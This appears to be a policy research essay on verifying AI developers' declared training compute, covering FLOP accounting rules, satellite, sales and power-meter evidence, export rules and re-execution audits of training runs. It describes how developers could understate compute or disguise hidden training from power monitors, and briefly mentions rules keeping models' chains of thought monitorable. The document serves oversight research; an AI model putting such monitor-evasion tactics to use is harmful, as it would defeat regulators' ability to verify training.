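The developer could also lie about the number format. Suppose it runs 4,000 chips for 60 days in an 8-bit format with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. The real total is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If it declares a 16-bit format with half that peak, the declared total falls to 8.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The chip count, dates and utilisation on the form would all be true and look ordinary. Asking for the format removes ambiguity for honest developers, but a verifier also needs a way to confirm the answer.

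Erben and colleagues define utilisation (U) as the number of tokens the system processes per second, divided by the most it could process with that model and those chips. A developer that calculates U this way has already used P and D, so putting the result into the hardware formula just gives 6 × P × D back. The two totals will agree even if the token count is false, so their agreement is useful evidence only if U comes from a separate source, such as the chips' own activity logs. The utilisation figures for Trinity and Apertus above have the same limitation because they come from the model estimate. They can show whether the declared figures are plausible together, but they don't measure what the chips did.

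For a rented cluster, the cloud company's records can at least set a ceiling on the compute total a developer declares. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total use is an upper bound on the size of any single run, even if the company can't tell what the customer was doing.

### How much error to allow

The Commission lets developers choose their method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They should also record their assumptions and uncertainty. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could have a real total of up to 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within the margin. A developer that reports half its real total is outside the margin, because the real total is 100% higher than the reported one.

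Erben and colleagues report that estimates of training compute based on the model and on the hardware can differ by a factor of two when someone has to guess some of the inputs. They would therefore treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only if it were implausibly large, and they suggest a threshold of tenfold. That may be a fair standard for a penalty, but it is too lenient for deciding when to ask questions. A threefold gap in one developer's figures deserves an explanation, and an honest developer such as Arcee could provide one in an afternoon.

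Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulation because it is simple, works for any training method and reveals less about the model. They would accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every half hour. In their suggested guidance, however, developers make both estimates and take the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower figure. If the hardware estimate is a truthful 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the model estimate is a false 6 × 10^24, the harmonic mean is 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. A form should keep the two estimates separate, because averaging them would hide the gap between them, which is the best sign of a problem.

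### What the total has to include

Even an honest developer needs to know which work to count. By the simple formula, V4-Pro's pre-training comes to 97% of the EU threshold, so another 3 × 10^23 FLOP from any later stage would put it over. Whether it crosses the threshold may depend entirely on the accounting rules, and the available rules differ.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count nearly all the compute they use on a project, because any exclusion could be used to hide compute. Erben and colleagues start from guidance by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and mostly count only work that directly changes the final model's weights. The Commission takes a position between them.

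| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Include, but leave out training of reward models | Include, with the model's own attempts | Include |
| Making synthetic data | Include, with discarded data, unless the data are public | Leave out | Include, unless the data were already open and free |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out, unless teacher and student depend on each other's training | Include |
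| Failed runs and experiments | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out | Include |
| Weights from earlier models | Include | Include; if several models form a mixture of experts, count only the largest | Leave out if open and free, with an exception for the developer's own recent releases |
| Work that only makes the model safer | Leave out tests; include training | Include if it changes the weights | Leave out, with a justification |

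The simple formula undercounts compute for reinforcement learning because the model has to generate its training examples before it trains on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six more. If the developer keeps one attempt in four, each token used for training requires 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per active parameter, but the formula gives six. A form therefore needs to include the number of tokens the model generated as well as the number it trained on.

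The declaration also needs the number format for each stage. DeepSeek stores some of V4's weights in 4 bits while the model generates its attempts, and computes with 8-bit weights when updating it. The amount of compute that later training adds varies widely. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* page lists 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning, which used about 0.1% as much compute as Trinity's pre-training, compared with the 20% of the budget that DeepSeek spent on R1's later training.

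Generating synthetic data can take more compute than the training run. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity, mostly by having models rephrase documents. If the model that generated them had 13 billion active parameters, this took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16% of Trinity's pre-training compute. If it had 100 billion, this took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the pre-training. Those sizes are hypothetical, but they show how much synthetic data could change the total. The Commission would count this compute even though another company generated the data, as long as the data aren't public. It would also count the compute for data the developer threw away, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, all 100 count.

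Erben and colleagues would leave the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the total, partly because a developer can reuse the data in many models, and partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the work to count, so it would have been hard for the Commission to agree with them.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Casper and colleagues consider this the most serious loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which its developers partly distilled from R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out R1's compute. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines would have counted the teacher's training compute, but the final version excludes it. A company could now use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher that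 it never releases, distil it into a student with 5 × 10^24, and put only the student on the EU market. The student would be below the threshold unless the remaining work pushed it over, and the teacher might never come under the rules.

This structure has become common. V4-Pro's developers, for example, used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models, then distilled them into one. The Commission's rules exclude the specialists' training from the total, although much of the final model's skill in the specialists' subjects comes from it. Casper and colleagues have the better argument. If a regulator still prefers to exclude teachers from the threshold, it should at least ask for each teacher's name and compute on a separate line.

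Failed runs also need a separate line, so that a verifier can match the declaration to the cloud company's bill, which includes every hour. These runs can be large. *Pythia* (2023), an early study of open language models, lists 136,070 chip-hours for training one model of each size but 544,280 for the whole project, because its developers made two versions of each model and had to train both again. The experiments in *LinMix* took about 34,000 of the project's 51,000 chip-hours. Such work is a poor guide to how capable the final model is, so leaving it out of the threshold total is reasonable. But if the developer doesn't declare these hours separately, it could
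 pass off the hours spent on an undeclared model as failed experiments.

Rules for counting the compute behind reused weights can give totals that differ by a factor of ten. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25, though they concede that developers might exploit this. Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to train open models, since anyone can start from them for free. They suggest an exception for models the developer released recently, for example within the previous six months, because it could otherwise publish a half-finished model, download it and start counting from zero.

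Casper and colleagues propose that developers explain these choices in an itemised report. For each activity, such as preparing data or fine-tuning, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation, and justify any estimate or exemption. Adding the chip-hours and number format to each item would let a verifier apply whichever counting rule the law uses and recalculate old totals if the rule changes.

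They also propose a separate threshold for cost. Data written by people is expensive but takes almost no compute, while data written by models takes a lot of compute but little money, so a developer would find it harder to keep both figures low. An invoice can also help where a supplier won't disclose its compute. The Decoder puts the price of Trinity Large at roughly $20 million, or about $12 for each of the 1.6 million chip-hours. An auditor who knew the hourly rent Arcee paid per chip could work out how much of the $20 million went on something other than the declared run.

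## What hardware, location and dates let a verifier check

If a developer declares its chips, their location and the dates of a run, a verifier can compare those answers with evidence the developer doesn't control. A manufacturer sold the chips, a utility supplies the electricity, and a satellite can photograph the building. By contrast, often only the developer's own staff know how many tokens a model was trained on.

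### The most a cluster could have done

A verifier can calculate the maximum compute a run could have used by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run. This is the hardware formula with utilisation at 100%. For 100,000 H100 chips over 30 days, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a 16-bit format and twice that in an 8-bit format. A verifier who doesn't know the format should use the higher figure, because an honest declaration of an 8-bit run could exceed the lower one.

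Officials can use the ceiling on how much compute the declared hardware could perform between the declared dates to rule out clusters that are too small. Even in an 8-bit format, 500 H100s couldn't perform more than 7.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is below the EU threshold. Once officials have confirmed the chip count, they can spend their time on larger clusters. They need an address to confirm it, so an entry such as "our European cloud region" would not be enough. The ceiling won't help them catch a developer that understates its compute, because a low total always fits under it.

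### A month missing from the form

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. Suppose a developer with such a cluster accurately declares one run from March to May and another from July to September, leaving June unaccounted for. If the chips ran at the same utilisation in June as in May, they performed enough computation for another run at the threshold in California's law.

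Start and end dates help testers plan their work and let a verifier calculate the most compute each declared run could have used. They are not evidence that the developer declared every run. To provide that evidence, the developer also has to account for the time between declared runs. For example, it might state that the cluster served customers until 20 June and then stood idle during repairs. A verifier could check the first claim against customers' bills and the second against electricity meter readings.

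A form could require this account only for the cluster being declared, and only since the last declared run, which is much less than an account of all the company's computing. It should also cover chips that the declared run didn't use, because a third of this cluster could perform about 10^26 operations from March to May while the other two-thirds trained the declared model.

### Counting chips from outside

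A verifier can use satellite images to make a rough check without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds large data centres through news reports and images, studies building permits and company disclosures, and estimates each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Epoch AI also keeps dated records of construction and of the chips at each site. These records could expose a false start date, such as a claim that training began in March in a building that had no cooling until May.

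The chip count is less certain. Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly from the number and size of the cooling fans visible outside its buildings. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's researchers say these estimates can vary by as much as a factor of two, depending on fan speed. If the error can go either way, a site that seems to hold 100,000 chips might hold 50,000 or 200,000. A verifier could therefore use an image to refute a claim of 10,000 chips but not a claim of 70,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so a second team might have trouble reproducing a disputed estimate.

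A site is harder to verify if a state wants to hide it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that infrared images could reveal a concealed data centre by its heat, but that its builders could put it underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, which seems right when someone is determined to cheat. For a company building openly in Texas, images may be enough to confirm that the site exists and is roughly the declared size.

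Sales records can give a more exact count. Suppose a manufacturer sold a developer 150,000 H100s and the developer's declared sites hold 100,000. The other 50,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, so the developer should say where they are. Wasil and colleagues also propose that governments use customs data to look for imports far larger than a region's declared data centres need. One precedent is the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check arms exports before granting a licence and again after shipment. These checks work less well in a country that makes its own chips, and buyers can use shell companies to conceal their purchases.

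In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then check a declared chip count against each figure.

Inspectors can verify the number of chips by visiting the site, if the owner lets them in. But they would see only what was there that day, and a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or running one for customers. Wasil and colleagues think that detecting a forbidden run would probably require chips that log their own activity.

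### Checking where a chip is

Between visits, a verifier could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The reply has to carry a signature that only that chip can produce, or another machine near the server could reply in its place. This check might show that a chip had left the country, but not which of several nearby buildings it was in.

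Wasil and colleagues warn that nobody has established how well some hardware-based methods work in practice, but Congress may act before anyone does. In 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, reports that the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version. The tracking requirement would apply to exports, so it would help a verifier find American chips abroad but not check a run on chips that never left the United States.

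### Telling training from other work

None of this evidence shows what the chips were doing in June, but an electricity bill can help. At the 560 watts per chip that Apertus's developers assumed, 100,000 busy chips would use about 40 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. If the developer says the cluster was off and the bill shows 40 gigawatt-hours, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy. But if it says the cluster was serving customers, the bill can't show whether the chips were training a model instead. Wasil and colleagues expect that energy totals would reveal only large violations, and they call for more research on converting energy into FLOP.

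A verifier can learn more from more frequent measurements because training follows a regular pattern. Training involves working backwards through the error and updating the weights, which chips never do during inference, when they only run a finished model. Shavit saw no easy way to tell training from inference, but researchers have made considerable progress since.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training from counters built into the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing only its declared work (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single meter for a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

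| Study | What was measured | Conditions | Result without disguise | Result for the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters, once a second | Nine types of chip | About 98% accuracy | 43% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million times a second | One H200, 17 AI models, 25 kinds of non-AI work | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
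| Kimpson | Current, about 200,000 times a second | One H200, one small model, 23.4 hours | All training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of the whole site, 20 times a second | Simulation only | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected | As few as 27% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

The built-in counters need no extra equipment, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the developer controls the software that reads them. A developer could forge the readings or replay old ones from permitted work. An external probe avoids that problem as long as the developer can't tamper with it.

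The hardest disguise for Gargiulo and Kulp to detect was "diluted LoRA", which mixes brief LoRA updates with ordinary inference. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The extra test looks for the short dip in power that each update causes. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary full training of the same model. If a large run suffered the same losses, a developer could hide between 3 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP in the missing month instead of 10^26, which is still well above the EU threshold.

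### Declared work as a reference

Kimpson's method depends on what the developer declares. The verifier first records the chip's current while it does each kind of declared work, such as reading prompts, generating text or standing idle. An alarm sounds whenever the current looks different from these recordings, so the verifier doesn't need to guess how a developer might disguise training. In a test, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes.

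An incomplete list of permitted work would ruin this check. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The verifier would notice those false alarms. A developer could do more damage by secretly training a model during the recordings, because the verifier would then accept training as normal. The monitor's alarm threshold came from 340 five-second recordings of permitted work, and adding just 18 recordings of training made it miss one kind of hidden run. It raised no alarm on declared work and still caught undisguised training, so an obvious test wouldn't have revealed the problem. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings closely, even though they are only a small part of the declaration.

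False alarms would also multiply on a real cluster. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Monitoring 100 chips chosen at random would reduce this to about 11 an hour, and the sample would almost certainly include some chips from a hidden run that used a tenth of the cluster. But a developer that can see the probes can train on the other chips, so the verifier would have to move the probes without warning.

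### One meter for the whole site

A single meter on the building's supply avoids the sampling problem. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls at that rate. Kimpson and colleagues track this cycle even as its rate drifts, and find that a meter taking two readings a second would be fast enough.

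To evade detection, a developer could vary the amount of work in each step. In small-scale training, the strongest version of this method required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held at scale, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than one from an ordinary run of about 3 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could still break a compute limit but would gain much less from doing so.

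These results are promising, but nobody has yet shown that they hold in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues themselves chose the strength of the simulated inference signals, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector. In their simulation, the main job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, with smaller training jobs in the background. A secret run using a tenth of a busy site would be harder to detect than the one they tested.

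The studies are also not very independent. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used chips hosted by the same company, and Kulp and Baker both helped write the RAND working paper that proposed such sensors. The recordings cover ordinary inference and several forms of training, but not reinforcement learning. A developer could declare a small reinforcement-learning job and use it to hide a larger one, since a detector that reports "training" doesn't show how many FLOP the job used.

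Network traffic might help a verifier detect training, because chips training one model exchange far more data than chips answering separate customers. But all four studies relied on power or built-in counters. Baker and colleagues list analyzing traffic between chips as an open research problem, and its accuracy will be unknown until someone tests it against disguised training.

### What a gigawatt site is for

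A gigawatt cluster may be used for more than training. Epoch AI describes the large data centres it tracks as places where companies may experiment on, train and deploy models, and notes that the buildings at one site may not share a network. Anthropic's spending also suggests a mixture of uses, though the figures from its IPO filing cover the whole company and not one site. Belfield, by contrast, suggested in 2025 that a gigawatt cluster makes sense only for training. If that were true, a verifier could treat any such site as a training site and skip most of this work.

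A site's size is also weak evidence of how long it spends on training. If each H100 needs two kilowatts, including power for its server and cooling, a gigawatt would power 500,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in about six days and serve customers for the rest of the month. A gigawatt of capacity is therefore a good reason to ask a developer for training dates and an account of other uses, but not a substitute for that information.

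### Runs on several sites or rented chips

A developer can also divide a run among sites that each look too small to matter. Four sites with 25,000 H100s each would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations per site in 30 days, or about 10^26 in total. The form should therefore list every site the run used, with its chip count and dates, and describe the network links between them. If the links were too slow to keep the model's weights synchronized, the declared run couldn't have worked as described. A verifier should also ask about fast links to any site missing from the form.

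Renting spreads the evidence among several companies, so the form should name each of them:

| Who the form should name | What that company could show a verifier |
|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Electricity use, cooling equipment, dates of construction |
| Owner of the chips | Purchase records, serial numbers, transfers to other sites |
| Operator or cloud company | Which customer used which chips, and when |
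| Any intermediary that resold the computing | The real customer and the terms of the contract |
| Developer | Which jobs formed part of the run |

The form should show whether one company fills several of these roles, because two records from the same company are weaker evidence than two from independent companies. A verifier should also ask for each company's ultimate parent, because otherwise a developer could split a run among subsidiaries that appear unrelated.

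### The US limit on foreign data centres

A US export rule in force since 19 November 2026 depends on many of these details. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, says it should stop companies from getting around chip export restrictions by renting computing in third countries (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

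Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, because halving the bits doubles the speed. A form that asked for TPP as well as the chip type would avoid some of the confusion over number formats.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take almost 11 years to perform 10^26 operations, and in a full year they would fall just short of the EU threshold. The rule therefore applies to clusters far too small for the training runs that today's reporting laws cover.

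A company can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among "linked data centers", because the rule adds up their capacity. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. The rule also covers computing that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it extends to customers who train models on such a company's behalf. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier must presume a prohibited use.

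The rule doesn't require anyone to declare a training run. A licence depends on the customer and the capacity, so the supplier may never learn whether the customer trained a model. But National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how data centres check their customers. A verifier with access to those records could compare them with the owner, operator and customer named on a declaration form.

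The rule also applies when a data centre's use changes. Somebody must get authorisation before chips already installed abroad begin serving a restricted company above the limit. A training-run declaration could similarly require a developer that had declared a cluster as serving customers in June to notify the verifier before using it for training. The developer then couldn't explain an undeclared run as a change of plan.

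## Whether data, architecture and code can be checked without being revealed

A utility's records can confirm how much electricity a cluster used, but outsiders rarely hold comparable records of a model's data, architecture and code. Most of that evidence is in the developer's own files, the ones it most wants to keep secret. On a declaration form, the developer could describe these files in words, or give a cryptographic commitment to them and open them later for a check.

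### What each entry is for

The numbers of training tokens and active parameters are mainly useful for the compute check, because a verifier needs both to estimate the total FLOP from the model.

A verifier who knows the data sources can tell whether the developer used forbidden or hazardous material, such as biological sequences. The data can also determine which rule applies. The 2023 US order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so an official who knew only that a run used 10^24 operations couldn't tell whether the order covered it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds that an auditor who knows the data can choose better tests. If the data include texts on writing cyber exploits, for example, the auditor should test the model's hacking skills.

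Architecture and code matter for rules on how a model reasons or how a developer trains it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests a rule that would require developers to keep their models' chains of thought monitorable and would bar frontier models with "neuralese" architectures. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Neuralese models instead reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. A verifier could tell from the code which design a developer used, but not from a FLOP total.

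A form could cover part of this by asking, yes or no, whether the model feeds its own internal numbers back into itself in place of written reasoning. The answer would reveal very little about the design, and a false "no" would be an unambiguous lie. A general description of the architecture, such as the 20 or so words in the EU's form, might omit this.

### A description or a committed dataset

The EU's form relies on tick boxes and short written answers about the data. Officials can ask the developer about its answers and hold any false ones against it. But a developer that used forbidden data can leave it out, and the description will look just as complete.

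Some developers of open models release the weights, data and training recipe, but even then outsiders can't fully check how the model was trained. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*, an outsider who follows such a recipe exactly will still get slightly different weights. The outsider can't tell whether the difference comes from the hardware or from data the developer never disclosed.

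If the developer has committed to the dataset, the verifier can later count its tokens and search its text inside a secured facility. To learn whether that dataset produced the model, the verifier also has to repeat some of the training.

| Question | Written description | Committed dataset | Committed dataset, with some training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tokens does the declared dataset contain? | Developer's word | Verifier can count | Verifier can count |
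| Does it contain a known forbidden text? | Developer's word | Verifier can search | Verifier can search |
| Did the declared data produce this model? | Developer's word | Developer's word | Yes, for the parts repeated |
| Did the developer also train on other data? | Developer's word | Developer's word | Probably detectable if there was a lot of it |

Even if the training is repeated, the dataset still has to be searched for forbidden material. If a developer commits to a dataset containing such material and trains on exactly that dataset, every repeated computation will match.

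### Repeating parts of a run

Shavit's procedure uses re-execution to test whether the committed files really produced the model. After the developer files its hashes, the verifier randomly picks some segments of the training run, each the stretch between two checkpoints. It repeats the training in each segment and compares the result with the recorded checkpoint. The random numbers used to pick the segments must be generated after the hashes are filed. Otherwise, the developer could falsify only the segments it knows nobody will check.

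The weights alone are not enough to repeat a segment. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the running averages that the training program uses to adjust the weights, the state of its random-number generator, the position in the dataset and the schedule for the size of each adjustment. If any of these is missing, even an honestly reported segment may not repeat correctly.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of check and argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Other researchers have since constructed false records that passed early schemes with less work than honest training. Later research has therefore focused on limiting what a developer can choose after the fact and making the comparison stricter.

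### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the segments is false, each check misses them with probability 1 − f, and all k checks miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on small models, where it roughly matched the measurements.

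The formula slightly understates the chance of detection for short runs, because a verifier wouldn't check the same segment twice. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a verifier checks 10 of 200 steps, and 10 of the 200 are false. The exact chance of detection is 40.9%, while the formula gives 40.1%.

The number of checks depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. This makes sampling attractive for very large runs, but it also limits what the verifier can prove:

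| Share of segments that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| One segment in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

Sampling is good evidence that most of a record is true, but poor evidence that no dangerous dataset was used. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 330 billion tokens, so a developer could hide a great deal of hazardous material in far less than 1% of a run.

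Checks can deter a developer from cheating even if they aren't certain to catch it. *A system overview* applies a standard idea from cryptography, that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If 1% of segments were false, 100 checks would catch the cheating 63% of the time. That might deter a company that could lose its right to sell the model, but a state that expected a decisive military advantage might accept the risk.

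Shorter segments reduce the amount of training that checks must repeat, but the developer has to store more checkpoints. Checking 300 segments repeats 30% of the training if the run has 1,000 segments, and 0.3% if it has 100,000. The state saved for OPEN-1B, the model that Donaghy and colleagues trained, takes about 10 bytes per parameter, with two for the weight and eight for the running averages. In the same formats, one checkpoint of a model with V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take 16 terabytes. A thousand checkpoints would take 16 petabytes, and 100,000 would take 1.6 exabytes.

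Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce how much training the verifier must repeat. The developer keeps widely spaced checkpoints from the original run. When the verifier picks a segment between two of them, the developer repeats that segment and saves more closely spaced checkpoints. The verifier then picks a shorter segment, and they continue until the segment is small enough for the verifier to repeat. If the computation repeats exactly, the developer could also file a hash of every step during the original run, which would let the verifier confirm that the recreated checkpoints match the originals.

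### Looking for suspicious segments

A verifier might need fewer checks if it could spot unusual segments. Xia and colleagues used the developer's reported figures to rank steps by how sharply the model's error changed and how far the weights moved. They then checked some high-ranking steps and some chosen at random.

In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion parameters, the high-ranking group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. On a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but lengthened it by 38% in a test with skipped steps. The researchers also knew which steps they had falsified when they set the number of checks, which a real verifier would not know.

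Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about statistics. Their verifier trains its own version of the model and compares the two runs' figures. This caught strong tampering that affected every step, but no statistical test they tried rated invented runs with realistic figures as more suspicious than honest ones. Only re-execution caught those. Because the verifier trains its own model, the whole procedure also cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model once, which would be far too much for a frontier model. Random re-execution should therefore be the main check, with the developer's reported figures used only to choose a few more segments to re-execute.

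### Why an honest repeat may not match

Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. If it adds another 4, the result is still 1,000. But if it first adds the two 4s and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010.

AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of chip add them in different orders, which can change the total because of rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) also lists differences in how chips round and how they treat numbers very close to zero. These small differences can accumulate over a run and change the final weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied. But if the verifier allows some difference, a cheat can exploit that allowance.

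*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes one solution, in which the developer calculates with extra digits and then rounds. When a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the developer records which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same models. Comparing weights at every step, as in proof-of-learning, would have taken more than 140 times as much storage and still left some errors.

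In this method, the auditor repeats the entire run, which is too expensive for a frontier model. The method is better suited to settling a dispute. The auditor and the developer compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and keep halving until they reach the first disputed step. Finding that step among 80,000 would take about 17 comparisons, and a judge could repeat that step alone.

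Another solution is to make every chip do the arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that does this, and a procedure for a referee to settle disagreements between parties that each ran the same training. The referee can reach the right answer if at least one party is honest. That assumption could be reasonable for competing cloud companies but would be hard to guarantee if one state controlled all the parties.

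*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much the gradients normally differ when the same honest training is run on different chips. Gradients are the adjustments that the training program calculates for the weights. During an audit, the verifier rejects a segment if its gradients differ by more than honest ones do. The method compares gradients because later operations can shrink the trace that tampering leaves in the weights.

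### What the experiments achieved

Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs less computation, so that a verifier could apply it to every segment. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this effect fades as training continues. If a segment contained the documents a developer claims, the next checkpoint should therefore predict them better than similar documents the model has never seen. Testing 1% of the data added 1.3% to the computation used for training.

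They also proposed a defence against developers who search for a false dataset that fits the finished model. The developer must derive the model's starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the data completely changes both, so a developer who alters the data afterwards produces a record that no longer fits.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, the prediction test detected when the developer had left out even a small part of the declared data. It couldn't detect data that the developer had added, because the verifier doesn't have that data to test. Re-execution detected additions when a segment contained 50% more data of the same kind or 5% more of a different kind. The researchers concede that their tools would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The extra data in the experiments were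 ordinary web text and computer code, so the results don't show how well the tools would detect added biological sequences.

Later experiments have used larger models and stricter comparisons:

| Study | Largest language model trained or replayed | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Caught all scalable published attacks of the time, but not small additions of data | 1.3% of training compute, plus repeated segments |
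| Srivastava and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Exact match on three types of chip | Auditor repeats the whole run |
| Su and colleagues, 2026 | A Qwen3 model, post-training only | No tested attack passed; fewer than 0.5% of honest checks failed under fixed settings | 14.3% more computation |
| Xia and colleagues, 2026 | 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 2,100 steps repeated exactly across several models | Depends on the number of steps checked |
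| Donaghy and colleagues, 2026 | 1.61 billion parameters, full pre-training | Anyone can repeat any step exactly, on several types of hardware | Training about five times slower |

Su and colleagues also tried an attack designed to get past the verifier's rules. It got past each of three earlier methods, including those of Jia and colleagues and Choi and colleagues, in at least one setting, but never got past Su and colleagues' own method. But they chose the attacks themselves, and they don't claim to detect tampering that leaves the gradients within the normal range.

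Even a low false-alarm rate matters when an audit checks many segments. If each honest segment had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, an audit of 300 would have a 78% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At a rate of 0.055%, the average across tests that varied the data, chips and other settings, that chance would be about 15%. After a single mismatch, a verifier should therefore rerun the segment on another machine, and penalise the developer only if the mismatch remains.

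OPEN-1B is the best evidence that exact re-execution can work for a whole pre-training run. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 chips. The run took 80,957 steps and about 28 days of training. The team had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times because of engineering problems, and used the repeated steps to confirm that the hashes matched. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

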